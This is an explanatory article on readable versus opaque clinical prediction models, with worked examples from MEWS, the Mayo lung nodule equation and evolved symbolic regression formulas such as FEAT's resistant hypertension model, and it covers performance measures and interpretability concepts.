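# Readable formulas and opaque models in clinical prediction

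## What does it mean for a clinician to interpret a prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns facts about a patient into a risk or a yes-or-no classification. Doctors and nurses use these models to decide whom to test, watch or treat. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for researchers who publish such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance of a later event. Some models are simple enough for a nurse to work out with a pencil, while others contain thousands of steps and need a computer. Researchers call a model interpretable, or readable, if a trained user can follow and check its whole calculation, and opaque, or a black box, if users cannot.

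The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) is a readable model that hospital staff use to find ward patients whose condition may soon get much worse. A nurse measures systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure figures), heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, notes how alert the patient is, looks up the points for each and adds them. Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, used a simplified version without the alertness item, which their hospital records did not hold in a structured form. It has these points:

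| Points | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Heart rate (per minute) | Breaths per minute | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101–199 | 51–100 | 9–14 | 35.0–38.4 |
| 1 | 81–100 | 41–50 or 101–110 | 15–20 | |
| 2 | 71–80, or 200 and above | 40 and below, or 111–129 | below 9, or 21–29 | below 35.0, or 38.5 and above |
| 3 | 70 and below | 130 and above | 30 and above | |

Suppose a patient has a systolic pressure of 96, a heart rate of 104, 22 breaths a minute and a temperature of 37.2. The patient gets 1 point for pressure, 1 for heart rate, 2 for breathing and 0 for temperature, for a total of 4. Aldeia and colleagues treat 3 or more as high risk, so this patient counts as high risk. The nurse can also see that if the patient's breathing slowed to 14 breaths a minute, the total would drop to 2, below the threshold.

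Clinicians set these points by judgement. Subbe, Kruger and colleagues tested the full score on 673 emergency admissions to a hospital in Wrexham, Wales, in *Validation of a modified Early Warning Score in medical admissions* (2001). They counted deaths, emergency calls to the resuscitation team and moves to intensive or high-dependency care. At least one of these happened to 7.9% of patients whose highest score was 0 to 2, 12.7% of those who reached 3 or 4, and 30% of those who reached 5 or more. Risk rose with the total score, but some of the individual points did not match risk. A high temperature adds 2 points, yet feverish patients had about the same risk as patients with a normal temperature (a ratio of 0.9, though with so few patients the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.8). A low temperature also adds 2 points, but its ratio was 5.9. Researchers could test each row of the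 table because they could see it.

### Equations and trees

Many prediction models use finer weights than whole points. The usual form is the logistic model, and a well-known example comes from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. It estimates the chance that a nodule, a small round spot on a lung scan, is cancer. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules*, give the equation:

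x = −6.8272 + 0.0391 × age + 0.7917 × smoking history + 1.3388 × earlier cancer + 0.1274 × diameter in mm + 1.0407 × spiculation + 0.7838 × upper lobe

probability of cancer = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Spiculation means a spiky edge. The yes-or-no items count as 1 or 0, and the coefficients are the numbers that multiply the inputs. The sum x is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. For a 65-year-old smoker with no earlier cancer and a smooth 15 mm nodule in the upper part of the lung, x is −6.827 + 2.542 + 0.792 + 1.911 + 0.784, or about −0.80. The second line turns this into a probability of 31%. A spiky edge would add 1.04 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.8 whatever the other inputs are. For this patient, it would raise the probability to 56%.

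Someone has to set a threshold to turn a probability into a decision. *The Value of a Seven-Autoantibody Panel Combined with the Mayo Model* cites American guidelines that favor watchful waiting for a probability below 5%, a needle biopsy from 5% to 65%, and surgery above that. Under these guidelines, both versions of this patient would have a biopsy.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions rather than a sum, and each path through it ends in a group with its own estimated risk. *Prediction models and risk scores in different types of heart failure* describes the ADHERE tree, which sorts patients in hospital with acute heart failure by their risk of dying there. Its questions concern blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear (above or below 43 mg/dl), then systolic pressure (115 mmHg), then creatinine, another kidney measure (2.75 mg/dl). The estimated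 risk ranges from 2.1% in the lowest-risk group to 21.9% in the highest-risk group.

### How researchers measure performance

A model tends to perform better on the patients used to build it than on new ones. Researchers therefore fit the model to training data and measure its performance on test data from other patients. The Mayo Clinic's team fitted the equation to 419 of its 629 patients and tested it on the other 210.

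Two common measures depend on the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are true cases. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well six scores predicted death on the ward or a move to intensive care within 24 hours, using 362,926 hospital stays. At a threshold of 3, MEWS had a sensitivity of 43.7% and a positive predictive value of 8.2%. Per 10,000 scores, that means roughly 590 alarms, of which 48 were correct, and about 60 missed alarms. Raising the threshold to 4 roughly doubled the positive predictive value to 16.9% but cut the sensitivity to 27.6%. The results also change when patients are counted instead of individual scores. Over a whole stay, 82.6% of the patients who deteriorated had reached a score of 3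 beforehand, but 36.3% of all patients reached it at some point.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It needs no threshold, and 0.5 is guessing while 1 is perfect. Suppose two sick patients score 6 and 3, and four well patients score 5, 2, 1 and 0. The sick patient scores higher in seven of the eight possible sick-well pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Edelson and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.757 for MEWS. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.704 for MEWS across 1.8 million admissions to 21 hospitals.

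AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds. One way to compute it is to go down the ranking from the top, note at each true case the share of patients so far who are true cases, and average these shares. In the example, the shares are 1 of 1 at the score of 6 and 2 of 3 at the score of 3, so the AUPRC is 0.83. If there were ten well patients at each of the four well scores instead of one, the AUROC would stay at 0.875, but the share at the score of 3 would fall to 2 of 12 and the AUPRC to 0.58.

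Many researchers prefer AUPRC for rare conditions because it responds to rarity in this way, and Aldeia and colleagues give that reason for using it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that this preference has no general basis. They showed that AUROC weights all false alarms equally, while AUPRC gives most weight to those among the highest scores. AUPRC is therefore better suited to a ward where false alarms are the greater concern than to one where missed cases are. They also proved that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in whom the condition is common over groups in whom it is rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends AUROC and calls AUPRC inadvisable. Neither measure covers calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, so a model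 can rank patients perfectly and still predict twice the true risk for everyone.

Readable models can do poorly on all of these counts. The Mayo equation had an AUROC of 0.83 in its training group and 0.80 in its test group, but Du and colleagues cite a study of Chinese patients in which it reached only 0.653. *Avaliação da Acurácia do Escore ADHERE em uma Coorte Brasileira* reports an AUROC of 0.69 for the ADHERE tree in Brazilian patients. Only the tree's question about urea separated patients with different death rates, and its question about blood pressure did not sort them as intended. A clinician could have followed every step of either model without learning of these problems.

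### Three kinds of transparency

In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) define interpretability as a clinician's ability to understand how and why a model labels a particular patient positive or negative. They call the concept somewhat subjective. Lipton (2016) had argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word covers several different ideas, so a claim about interpretability means little unless its author specifies which one they mean. He distinguished three kinds of transparency.

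Simulatability means that a person can take a patient's data and work through the whole model in a reasonable time. A person can work through MEWS in under a minute, and the Mayo equation with a calculator. Because simulatability depends on a model's size, Lipton concluded that no family of models has it by nature. A linear model with very many inputs or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. An experiment by Aldeia and colleagues supports this conclusion. They trained decision trees on hospital records to reproduce mean arterial pressure, which is one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic (the lower figure). The trees averaged about 11,700 parts, because a tree can only imitate a smooth sum with a great many small steps. Nobody could take in such a tree, although a single patient's path through it may be quite short. Lipton also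 noted that a large model can require little work for one prediction.

Decomposability means that each input, coefficient and calculation makes sense by itself. For example, the Mayo coefficient for a spiky edge can be understood as a multiplier of the odds. Requiring meaningful inputs rules out some models built on heavily processed data. Lipton warned against trusting coefficients too readily, because they depend on what else is in the model. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

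A model can be decomposable without being simulatable, or the reverse. A logistic model with 300 plain inputs is decomposable, but few people would work it through by hand. A three-term formula built on an obscure laboratory index is easy to compute but hard to make sense of. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured the two properties separately. For simulatability, people had to pick a formula's correct output from several choices. For decomposability, they had to judge how the formula behaves as one variable moves within a range.

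Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single best solution. Lipton pointed out that deep networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation, had no such guarantee. MEWS was based on clinical judgement and had no training procedure. Symbolic regression, a kind of machine learning that searches for a formula to fit the data, often begins with random candidates, so the course of the search is unpredictable even though anyone may be able to compute the final formula. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts models by Lipton's three properties, therefore describes symbolic regression as aiming at simulatability. Lipton added that human judgement has none of the three properties.

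### Explaining a model and explaining a disease

Lipton distinguished all of this from post-hoc explanation, in which a second method produces an account of a trained model's output. The account may be a sentence, a list of similar past patients, a map of the image regions that most affected the result, or a simple equation that approximates the model for patients similar to the one being assessed. Such accounts can be useful, and they don't reduce the model's accuracy. But they give a doctor a substitute for the model's calculation, whereas a nurse can read the MEWS calculation itself in its table. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if the substitute matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original.

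Rudin also wrote that a model may be a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. Even a short formula is opaque to its users if it is secret. Three of the six early warning scores that Edelson and colleagues compared were proprietary.

A clinician can understand how a model computes its answer without knowing why patients fall ill. Lipton described a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who took the coefficient for a fact about the disease would conclude that asthma protects the lungs, and a hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would withhold the treatment that had kept those patients alive. Clinicians can find the odd coefficient by reading the model, but they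 need medical knowledge to see what is wrong with it.

### The claim about short formulas

La Cava and colleagues used symbolic regression to find patients whose blood pressure stays high despite several drugs. Their formula had six inputs and a size of 11, where size measures a model's complexity. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, had a size of 119,760 on the same task. La Cava and colleagues considered even a logistic model of size 130 too large to understand intuitively. Collins and colleagues write more generally that flexible machine learning methods typically yield no simple equation, and that sometimes it is unclear even which inputs a model uses.

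Results like these are the basis for a broad claim that clinicians can read and check short evolved formulas, but not deep networks or ensembles (models such as random forests and boosted trees that combine many small trees). The claim is hard to dispute for simulatability, given the difference between a size of 11 and one of 119,760. It is less certain for decomposability, which depends on what the parts of the formula are. One of the six inputs in the blood pressure formula is the year-to-year variation in how many visits a patient made while on two blood pressure drugs. A clinician can easily put that number into the formula, but may find it much harder to explain why it should matter.

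## How does machine learning evolve a short formula from patient records?

Symbolic regression searches for the form of a formula as well as its coefficients. When researchers fit a logistic model such as the Mayo equation, they choose the inputs and decide in advance to add them up, so the computer only has to find the coefficients. In symbolic regression, the computer starts with a list of inputs, such as the columns of a hospital's records, and a list of permitted operations, and looks for a combination that fits the data. Many programs do this by genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidate formulas and improves it by selection, mutation and recombination. The computer scientist John Koza popularised the method in the early 1990s.

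### Formulas as trees

Genetic programming stores each formula as a tree. The leaves are inputs and constants, and each operation is a node that joins the branches below it. In the tree for (SBP + DBP)/2, where SBP is systolic and DBP diastolic blood pressure, the division is at the top, with a plus sign on one branch and the number 2 on the other. SBP and DBP are below the plus sign. The computer works upwards from the leaves, so for a patient at 120/80 it adds to get 200 and then divides to get 100. The tree has a size of 5, counting its two operations and three leaves. Trees suit this kind of search because a program can replace any branch with another and still have a formula that it can compute.

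The number of possible trees grows very fast with size. Aldeia and colleagues had 77 inputs in their experiments on emergency patients. With only the four basic arithmetic operations and no constants, those inputs can form about 11 billion trees of size 7 and about 9 × 10²¹ of size 15, counting a + b and b + a separately.

Probably no fast method can be guaranteed to find the best formula for every dataset. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that such a method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof turns an older puzzle into a symbolic regression problem. One example of the puzzle is to reach a total of exactly 43 by adding the numbers 6, 9 and 20, using each as many times as needed. In the symbolic regression version, the three numbers are measurements from one patient, 43 is the value to predict,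 and addition is the only permitted operation. A formula with no error exists only if the puzzle has a solution. (For 43 it has none, while 44 is four 6s and a 20.) Computer scientists already knew that puzzles of this kind are hard in general, so symbolic regression must be hard too. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) offers a second proof, which allows for nested functions such as sin(cos(x²)).

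Both proofs concern the hardest cases, so it may still be possible to find a good formula for a particular hospital's records. But they explain why researchers settle for methods that may miss the best formula.

### One round of evolution

Suppose the computer has to discover the formula for mean arterial pressure, SBP/3 + 2·DBP/3, from three patients with blood pressures of 120/80, 150/90 and 100/70. The correct answers are 93.3, 110 and 80. The search begins with random trees, including the first three formulas in this table. The fourth arises later.

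| Formula | 120/80 | 150/90 | 100/70 | Mean squared error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBP | 80 | 90 | 70 | 226 | 1 |
| (SBP + DBP)/2 | 100 | 120 | 85 | 56 | 5 |
| 80 + (SBP − DBP)/3 | 93.3 | 100 | 90 | 67 | 7 |
| DBP + (SBP − DBP)/3 | 93.3 | 110 | 80 | 0 | 7 |

The computer scores each formula by its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its results and the correct values. It then selects parents for the next generation. Selecting by this score would favor the plain average, (SBP + DBP)/2, over 80 + (SBP − DBP)/3, even though the second formula is exactly right for the first patient and contains a piece that the correct formula needs.

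Lexicase selection gives such formulas a better chance. To choose one parent, the computer puts the patients in a random order. It keeps only the formulas with the smallest error for the first patient, then keeps the best of those for the next patient, and continues until one formula is left. If the patient at 120/80 comes first, the computer selects 80 + (SBP − DBP)/3. If the patient at 100/70 comes first, it selects the plain average. At 150/90 the two formulas have equal errors, so the choice depends on the next patient. Exact ties are rare in real data, so the first patient alone would usually determine the choice. To avoid this, epsilon-lexicase selection also keeps formulas whose error is within a small margin, called epsilon, of the best. La Cava and colleagues used it because it helps preserve formulas that work for rare or difficult patients.

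Crossover, or recombination, exchanges branches between two parents. If the computer swaps the 80 in one parent with the DBP in the plain average, it gets two new formulas. One is DBP + (SBP − DBP)/3, which is another way to write mean arterial pressure and gives 80 + 40/3 = 93.3 for the first patient. The other, (SBP + 80)/2, has the same mean squared error as the plain average. The computer picks the branches at random, so a good exchange happens by chance. In the doctoral thesis *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, Aldeia (2025) notes that a new formula may do worse than both its parents and that researchers still disagree about how much crossover helps.

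Mutation changes a single parent. It may turn a plus into a minus, insert or delete an operation, or replace a whole branch with a new random one. After crossover and mutation, the algorithm selects the next generation from the old and new formulas, and the cycle repeats. In their clinical experiments, Aldeia and colleagues kept a population of 500 formulas for 100 generations, so each run tried about 50,000 new ones.

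In 2006, Mitra, Almal and colleagues used genetic programming to evolve rules that each used the activity of at most seven genes to tell whether bladder cancer had spread to the lymph nodes (*The use of genetic programming in the analysis of quantitative gene expression*). The combined vote of eleven rules was right for 25 of the 31 patients in the validation group, but it found only 6 of the 10 whose cancer had spread. In 2014, Beck and Foster used genetic programming, alongside random forests and logistic regression, to recognise bacterial vaginosis from the mix of vaginal bacteria.

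### Keeping formulas short

Evolved formulas tend to grow without becoming more accurate, a problem known as bloat. Some branches do nothing, such as one that adds zero, and others fit chance patterns in the training data. Mitra and colleagues set a fixed limit on the number of genes to control this. Many later programs instead optimize accuracy and simplicity as separate goals.

One formula dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. In the table, the plain average dominates 80 + (SBP − DBP)/3 because it is smaller and more accurate. None of the other three formulas dominates another, so they form the Pareto front, the set of models that can be made more accurate only by making them larger. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how much accuracy is worth an extra operation.

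A procedure called NSGA-II uses the Pareto front to decide which formulas survive. It pools the old and new formulas and keeps half of them, taking the Pareto front first, then the front of those that remain, and so on. If the last front has too many formulas to fit, it keeps those that differ most from their neighbours in accuracy and complexity. The population therefore retains short, rough formulas alongside longer, more accurate ones, and either kind can supply useful branches.

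Measuring a formula by its size treats a sine and a plus sign as equally simple, so many programs give each part a score for how hard it is to understand. In Aldeia's list, a constant scores 2; an input, a plus or a minus 3; a multiplication 4; a division or a logarithm 5; and a sine 6. These scores add up to 16 for the plain average and 22 for the correct formula. Another rule in the thesis multiplies the score of each operation by the total score of whatever lies beneath it, which gives nested operations high scores. Under that rule the two formulas score 100 and 309. Aldeia and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are arbitrary, and nobody has shown that a clinician finds a sine exactly twice as hard to understand as a plus sign.

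Researchers can also exclude operations, such as the tangent, from the search. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) describes a search through Titanic passenger records that produced tan(−0.607 − tan(age)). This formula has five parts, as many as the average of two blood pressures, but tan(age) is about 0.7 at age 32 and about −75 at age 33. In Lipton's terms, the formula is simulatable but not decomposable.

Finally, a program can simplify the formulas it has found. La Cava and colleagues' program removes redundant operations, such as a double NOT. If two branches are perfectly correlated, it drops the one less closely related to the outcome. It then tries deleting other branches and keeps each deletion only if performance hardly changes. On 20 test problems, this simplification and a restricted set of operations together cut formula size by more than half with little loss of accuracy. Allowing only one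 evolved feature per model cut the median size by a further 71%, but accuracy fell markedly, so La Cava and colleagues did not adopt that limit.

### FEAT

La Cava and colleagues' program is called FEAT, short for feature engineering automation tool. It keeps the familiar logistic model and evolves what goes into it:

log-odds of the condition = β₁Φ₁(x) + β₂Φ₂(x) + … + βₚΦₚ(x)

The short formula for stubborn high blood pressure has this form, where x is the patient's record, each Φ is an evolved feature, and each β is that feature's coefficient. A feature is a small tree that turns the record into a number. One might be "average systolic pressure above 130 AND more than three visits while on three drugs", which is 1 if true and 0 if false. When true, it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as a spiky edge does in the Mayo equation.

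The data came from 1,200 primary care patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. A physician read their charts to decide who had the condition, and FEAT received 331 inputs for each patient. Many were already summaries, such as the highest calcium result or the median number of visits per year on four or more drugs. This preparation affects how readable the formula is, because FEAT can combine inputs but cannot make an obscure one clearer.

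FEAT builds its first formulas mostly from inputs that predict the condition well on their own. It permits only five operations: less than, greater than, AND, OR and NOT. It turns a measurement into a yes-or-no item by comparing it with a threshold, which it chooses using Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p of a group has the condition, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two random draws from the group differ. For example, if 4 of 10 patients have the condition, the impurity is 0.48. Suppose a threshold puts all 4 among the 5 patients with the highest readings. The impurity is then 0.32 in that group and 0 in the other, an average of 0.16. A lower average means the threshold better separates patients who have the condition from those who don't.

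FEAT evolves the features and fits their coefficients at the same time. It chooses parents by epsilon-lexicase selection and survivors by NSGA-II. Its accuracy goal is the balanced logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and stops the more common group of patients from dominating the result.

FEAT ends a run with a Pareto front of formulas. It picks the one with the lowest loss on the 20% of training patients set aside for this choice. For stubborn high blood pressure, larger formulas always fit the remaining training patients better, but beyond a certain size they did worse on the patients set aside.

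A different random start can also lead to a different formula. La Cava and colleagues therefore ran FEAT ten times, discarded the quarter of the formulas with the lowest AUPRC on the patients set aside, and chose the smallest of the rest. They described this as ad hoc. It favours a short formula that works well, but there may be others of similar length and accuracy that use different inputs.

### Brush

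FEAT adds up yes-or-no features well, but many clinical rules treat groups of patients differently. Aldeia and colleagues designed Brush, a newer program, to put if-then rules anywhere in a formula. It uses a split node, which has three branches: a condition, a formula for when the condition is true, and another for when it is false. Each branch can contain arithmetic or further splits. A decision tree also uses splits, but its branches end in fixed values instead of formulas.

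Brush sets the threshold of a split to make the outcomes within each side as alike as possible. Suppose six patients breathe 12, 16, 18, 22, 24 and 30 times a minute, and only the last three are at high risk. A threshold of 17 would leave one low-risk patient among the three high-risk ones. A threshold of 20 separates the groups, so Brush would choose it over 17. The simpler kind of split tests a single input, and the computer tries every input and threshold. The more flexible kind tests a formula supplied by evolution, so the computer only has to find the threshold.

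Early genetic programming drew constants at random and relied on selection to remove the bad ones, which was slow. Brush fits the constants directly. Any node can carry a multiplier, and mutation can switch it on or off. With multipliers on its two inputs, the simple tree SBP + DBP becomes a·SBP + b·DBP. Brush then uses the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which starts from a guess, calculates how the error would change if each constant moved slightly, and adjusts the constants step by step. For the three patients in the table, this would give the correct formula, with a = 0.333 and b = 0.667, without needing a chance crossover.

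This method can't find a threshold, because shifting a threshold slightly often moves no patient across it and so leaves the error unchanged. Brush therefore first fits the constants in the condition, then finds the best threshold, and finally fits each of the two branches using only the patients who reach it. For yes-or-no outcomes, a logistic function at the top of the tree turns the total into a probability.

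Brush selects parents and survivors the same way as FEAT. It also simplifies formulas in its own way, by replacing a large branch with a smaller one that gives nearly the same predictions. The splits help noticeably with rule-like problems. When Aldeia and colleagues used Brush to reproduce the high-risk warnings of the simplified MEWS from patient records, the average AUPRC was 0.95 with split nodes and 0.88 without them. This tested whether the search could recover a known rule, since the warnings came from the score itself and not from what later happened to the patients.

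### Thresholds in clinical units

Deng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable Unit-Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression via Logistic-Gated Operators*, built thresholds into formulas in another way. They added a new operation, the logistic gate:

gate(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

The gate is close to 0 when x is well below the threshold b and close to 1 when x is well above it. The number a sets how sharply it changes. Suppose x is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and b is 4.7 mmol/L. With a = 2, the gate is 0.12 at a lactate of 3.7, 0.5 at 4.7 and 0.88 at 5.7. With a = 10, it is practically a switch. A variant called the soft gate multiplies the result by x, so the size of the measurement still affects the output above the threshold.

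The computer searches on a standardised scale, where each input has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. It then converts the threshold back to the original units by multiplying it by the input's original standard deviation and adding the original average. If lactate averages 2.3 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of 1.2 on the standardised scale becomes 4.7 mmol/L, which a clinician can compare directly with a guideline.

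Deng and colleagues compared 13 thresholds learned from two sets of intensive care records and an American health survey with guideline values. Four were within 10% of the guideline value and seven within 20%. The threshold for fasting glucose was 99 mg/dL against a guideline value of 100, and the one for mean arterial pressure was 69.9 mmHg against 65. The lactate threshold from one of the intensive care datasets was 4.7 against 2.0, and they interpreted the higher value as an alarm for extreme risk.

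Percentage differences make some of these matches look closer than they are. One learned threshold for oxygen saturation was 76% against a guideline value of 92%, which counts as within 20%. A patient at 80% would be in serious danger but still above the learned threshold. The formulas also predicted composite risk scores calculated from the same measurements, not deaths or complications, so the comparison can't show that patients' outcomes change at these thresholds. But because the thresholds are in ordinary units, a clinician can easily see that 76% is oddly low.

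### Language models as proposers

Random mutation and crossover ignore what the inputs mean, so they are as likely to divide a temperature by a patient's age as to subtract one blood pressure from another. Researchers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to suggest more sensible candidates, because these models have been trained on a great deal of scientific and medical text. *SymbolicLM* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model proposes formulas and other software searches among them and fits their constants. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), the language model writes each formula as a short computer program and leaves the coefficients blank to be fitted later. Selected formulas are then included in the next request as examples to improve on. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) optimizes several goals at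 once, as NSGA-II does, but uses a language model to produce the new formulas.

A single error figure doesn't show for which patients or values a formula fails, so the system in *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (2026) also has the language model write code to analyse the data. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *L2G-SR* that a formula with low error may still have the wrong structure. They trained a second model to estimate how close a candidate's tree is to that of the true formula, and used its estimates to help select parents. This makes sense for physics, where there may be a true equation to find. Mean arterial pressure also has a true formula, but a patient's risk of dying within a year probably doesn't, so it is less clear what structure a formula for that risk should have.

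These systems are also harder to test than random search, because a language model may reproduce a famous equation from its training data. *EvoMO-SR* uses test problems that add invented terms to known scientific models, and some with entirely random equations.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that produces clinical checklists with one point per item. A language model proposes items of permitted types, such as a measurement above a threshold, a ratio of two measurements or a change over time. It receives summary statistics but never individual patient records. Ordinary software then tests each item on the data and rejects it if it predicts too poorly alone or flags nearly the same patients as an accepted item. A second language model removes items that make no clinical sense,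 and a third suggests combinations. The software scores these combinations and sets the number of points that counts as high risk.

One resulting checklist estimates the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease. It gives one point each for lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value, lung function at or below 30%, a fall of at least 15% from the best result in five years, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. Across eight other prediction tasks, AgentScore had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.59 when a language model wrote the checklist from its medical knowledge, without the tests on data.

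A language model's knowledge makes its proposals sensible but may also narrow the search. Aldeia argues that language models tend to reproduce patterns in their training data, while random changes can produce something new. For instance, FEAT's blood pressure formula includes a calcium threshold that was missing from the rule clinicians had written. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in AgentScore, where the software never tests an item that the language model doesn't propose, even if it would have predicted well.

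## What can a clinician check in an evolved formula, and what can still mislead?

La Cava and colleagues' formula for stubborn high blood pressure (apparent treatment-resistant hypertension) adds up six items, so a clinician can check it item by item against a patient's record. The condition is called "apparent" because some patients' pressure may stay high only because they don't take their drugs. The researchers wanted to find these patients because up to 20% of them have primary aldosteronism, a treatable hormone disorder that doctors often miss. A positive result from the formula would prompt a doctor to consider testing for the disorder. The researchers expected about 1 in 7 patients with a positive result to have it.

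| Item | Coefficient | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| At least two visits while on three or more blood pressure drugs | 1.33 | × 3.8 |
| Average systolic pressure above 128.6 mmHg | 0.95 | × 2.6 |
| Year-to-year variation in the number of visits while on two blood pressure drugs | −0.52 | falls as variation rises |
| A median of at least 1.25 visits a year while on four or more drugs | 0.49 | × 1.6 |
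| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the clinical notes | 0.42 | × 1.5 |
| Highest calcium result above 10.1 mg/dL | 0.40 | × 1.5 |

Suppose a patient has made several visits while on three drugs, has an average systolic pressure of 134 and has 60 mentions of hypertension in the notes. These three features add 1.33 + 0.95 + 0.42 = 2.70 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 15. The resulting probability also depends on the patient's risk without these features. If that risk were 5%, the probability would be 44%. La Cava and colleagues set the threshold at 40%, so the result would be positive.

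### Checking the items one by one

A clinician can first check the direction of each item. More drugs, higher pressure and more mentions of hypertension all raise the prediction, as they should. The variation item is harder to check. The formula multiplies the amount of variation by −0.52, so high variability lowers the prediction. But La Cava and colleagues list the item as "a history of low variability" with that coefficient, which a reader could take to mean that low variability lowers the prediction. A patient who makes exactly three visits a year while on two drugs has a variation of zero, and so does one who never makes any. It isn't obvious why the item should treat these two patients alike.

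A clinician can also compare the thresholds with medical practice. A systolic pressure of 128.6 is close to 130, and La Cava and colleagues suggest that a future version could use 130 for pressure and 10 for calcium, or the laboratory's own upper limit for calcium. Rounder numbers would be easier to remember, but any threshold makes the predicted risk jump. If the patient above had an average pressure of 128.5 instead of 128.7, the odds would be 2.6 times lower. On the same assumption about the starting point, the probability would drop from 44% to 23%, and the result would be negative. No doctor would treat two patients differently because of a difference of 0.2 mmHg. The clinician can see when a patient is close to the threshold and give the result less weight. Moving the threshold to 130 would only move the jump. A gradual transition, like the logistic gate in the previous section, would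 remove it but make the calculation harder to do by hand.

A clinician can easily work out what the formula does with extreme values. The five yes-or-no items can add at most 3.59, which multiplies the odds by about 36. An average pressure of 129 and one of 190 both add 0.95, so the formula does not account for how severe the hypertension is. The calcium item uses the highest result on record, so one faulty test could permanently add 0.40.

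Formulas with division need more care. Wilstrup and Cave (2022, *Combining symbolic regression with the Cox proportional hazards model improves prediction*) used symbolic regression to transform the inputs of a standard survival model for heart failure. One transformed input was 1/E, where E is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. If someone typed 0.03 instead of 0.30, 1/E would jump from 3.3 to 33. Ferguson, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare*) warn that formulas built only from basic arithmetic can swing widely at the edges of the data.

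The formula doesn't show what happens when a measurement is missing. If the hospital's software stores a missing calcium result as zero, a patient who has never had the test gets the same prediction as one with normal calcium. To find out, someone has to read the code that prepares the records.

### An unexpected item and some false alarms

The calcium item surprised La Cava and colleagues, because the rule that clinicians had written for the same condition considered only drugs and blood pressure. When they went back to the data, they found that patients with resistant hypertension had 4.4 times the odds of a high calcium result. High results were also more common in patients who had spent more days on thiazide diuretics (blood pressure drugs that can disturb the body's calcium balance) or on beta-blockers. Another possible cause is an overactive parathyroid gland, which raises calcium and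 is associated with high blood pressure. La Cava and colleagues suspect that the item helped the formula find a few patients the clinicians' rule had missed, who were either on intensive treatment or had this gland disorder.

These explanations are plausible, but the analysis does not show which one applies to a particular patient. This matters because a doctor might respond to a drug side effect by changing the drug and to a gland disorder by ordering more tests. The figures also illustrate Lipton's warning about coefficients. Considered alone, high calcium is associated with 4.4 times the odds of the condition, but in the formula it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, probably because the other items, especially the drug counts, already account for much of the association.

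The formula also wrongly flagged some patients with heart failure or chronic kidney disease, and a reader can see why. It counts blood pressure drugs, but doctors prescribe many of the same drugs for heart failure, and no item records why a patient takes them. A larger logistic model on the same task lowered its predictions for such patients because it included diagnosis codes for heart failure and the highest creatinine result, a measure of kidney function. Some formulas on FEAT's Pareto front had similar items. FEAT rejected them because they did worse overall on the patients set aside for choosing a formula, though La Cava and colleagues think that with more cases to learn from, it might have chosen one.

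A clinician who knows about this gap can correct for it by ignoring a positive result in a patient with heart failure. There is no such simple correction for a random forest. When La Cava and colleagues examined a false positive from their random forest, many inputs seemed to have raised the prediction slightly, and nobody could tell how each had contributed without working through how the inputs interact.

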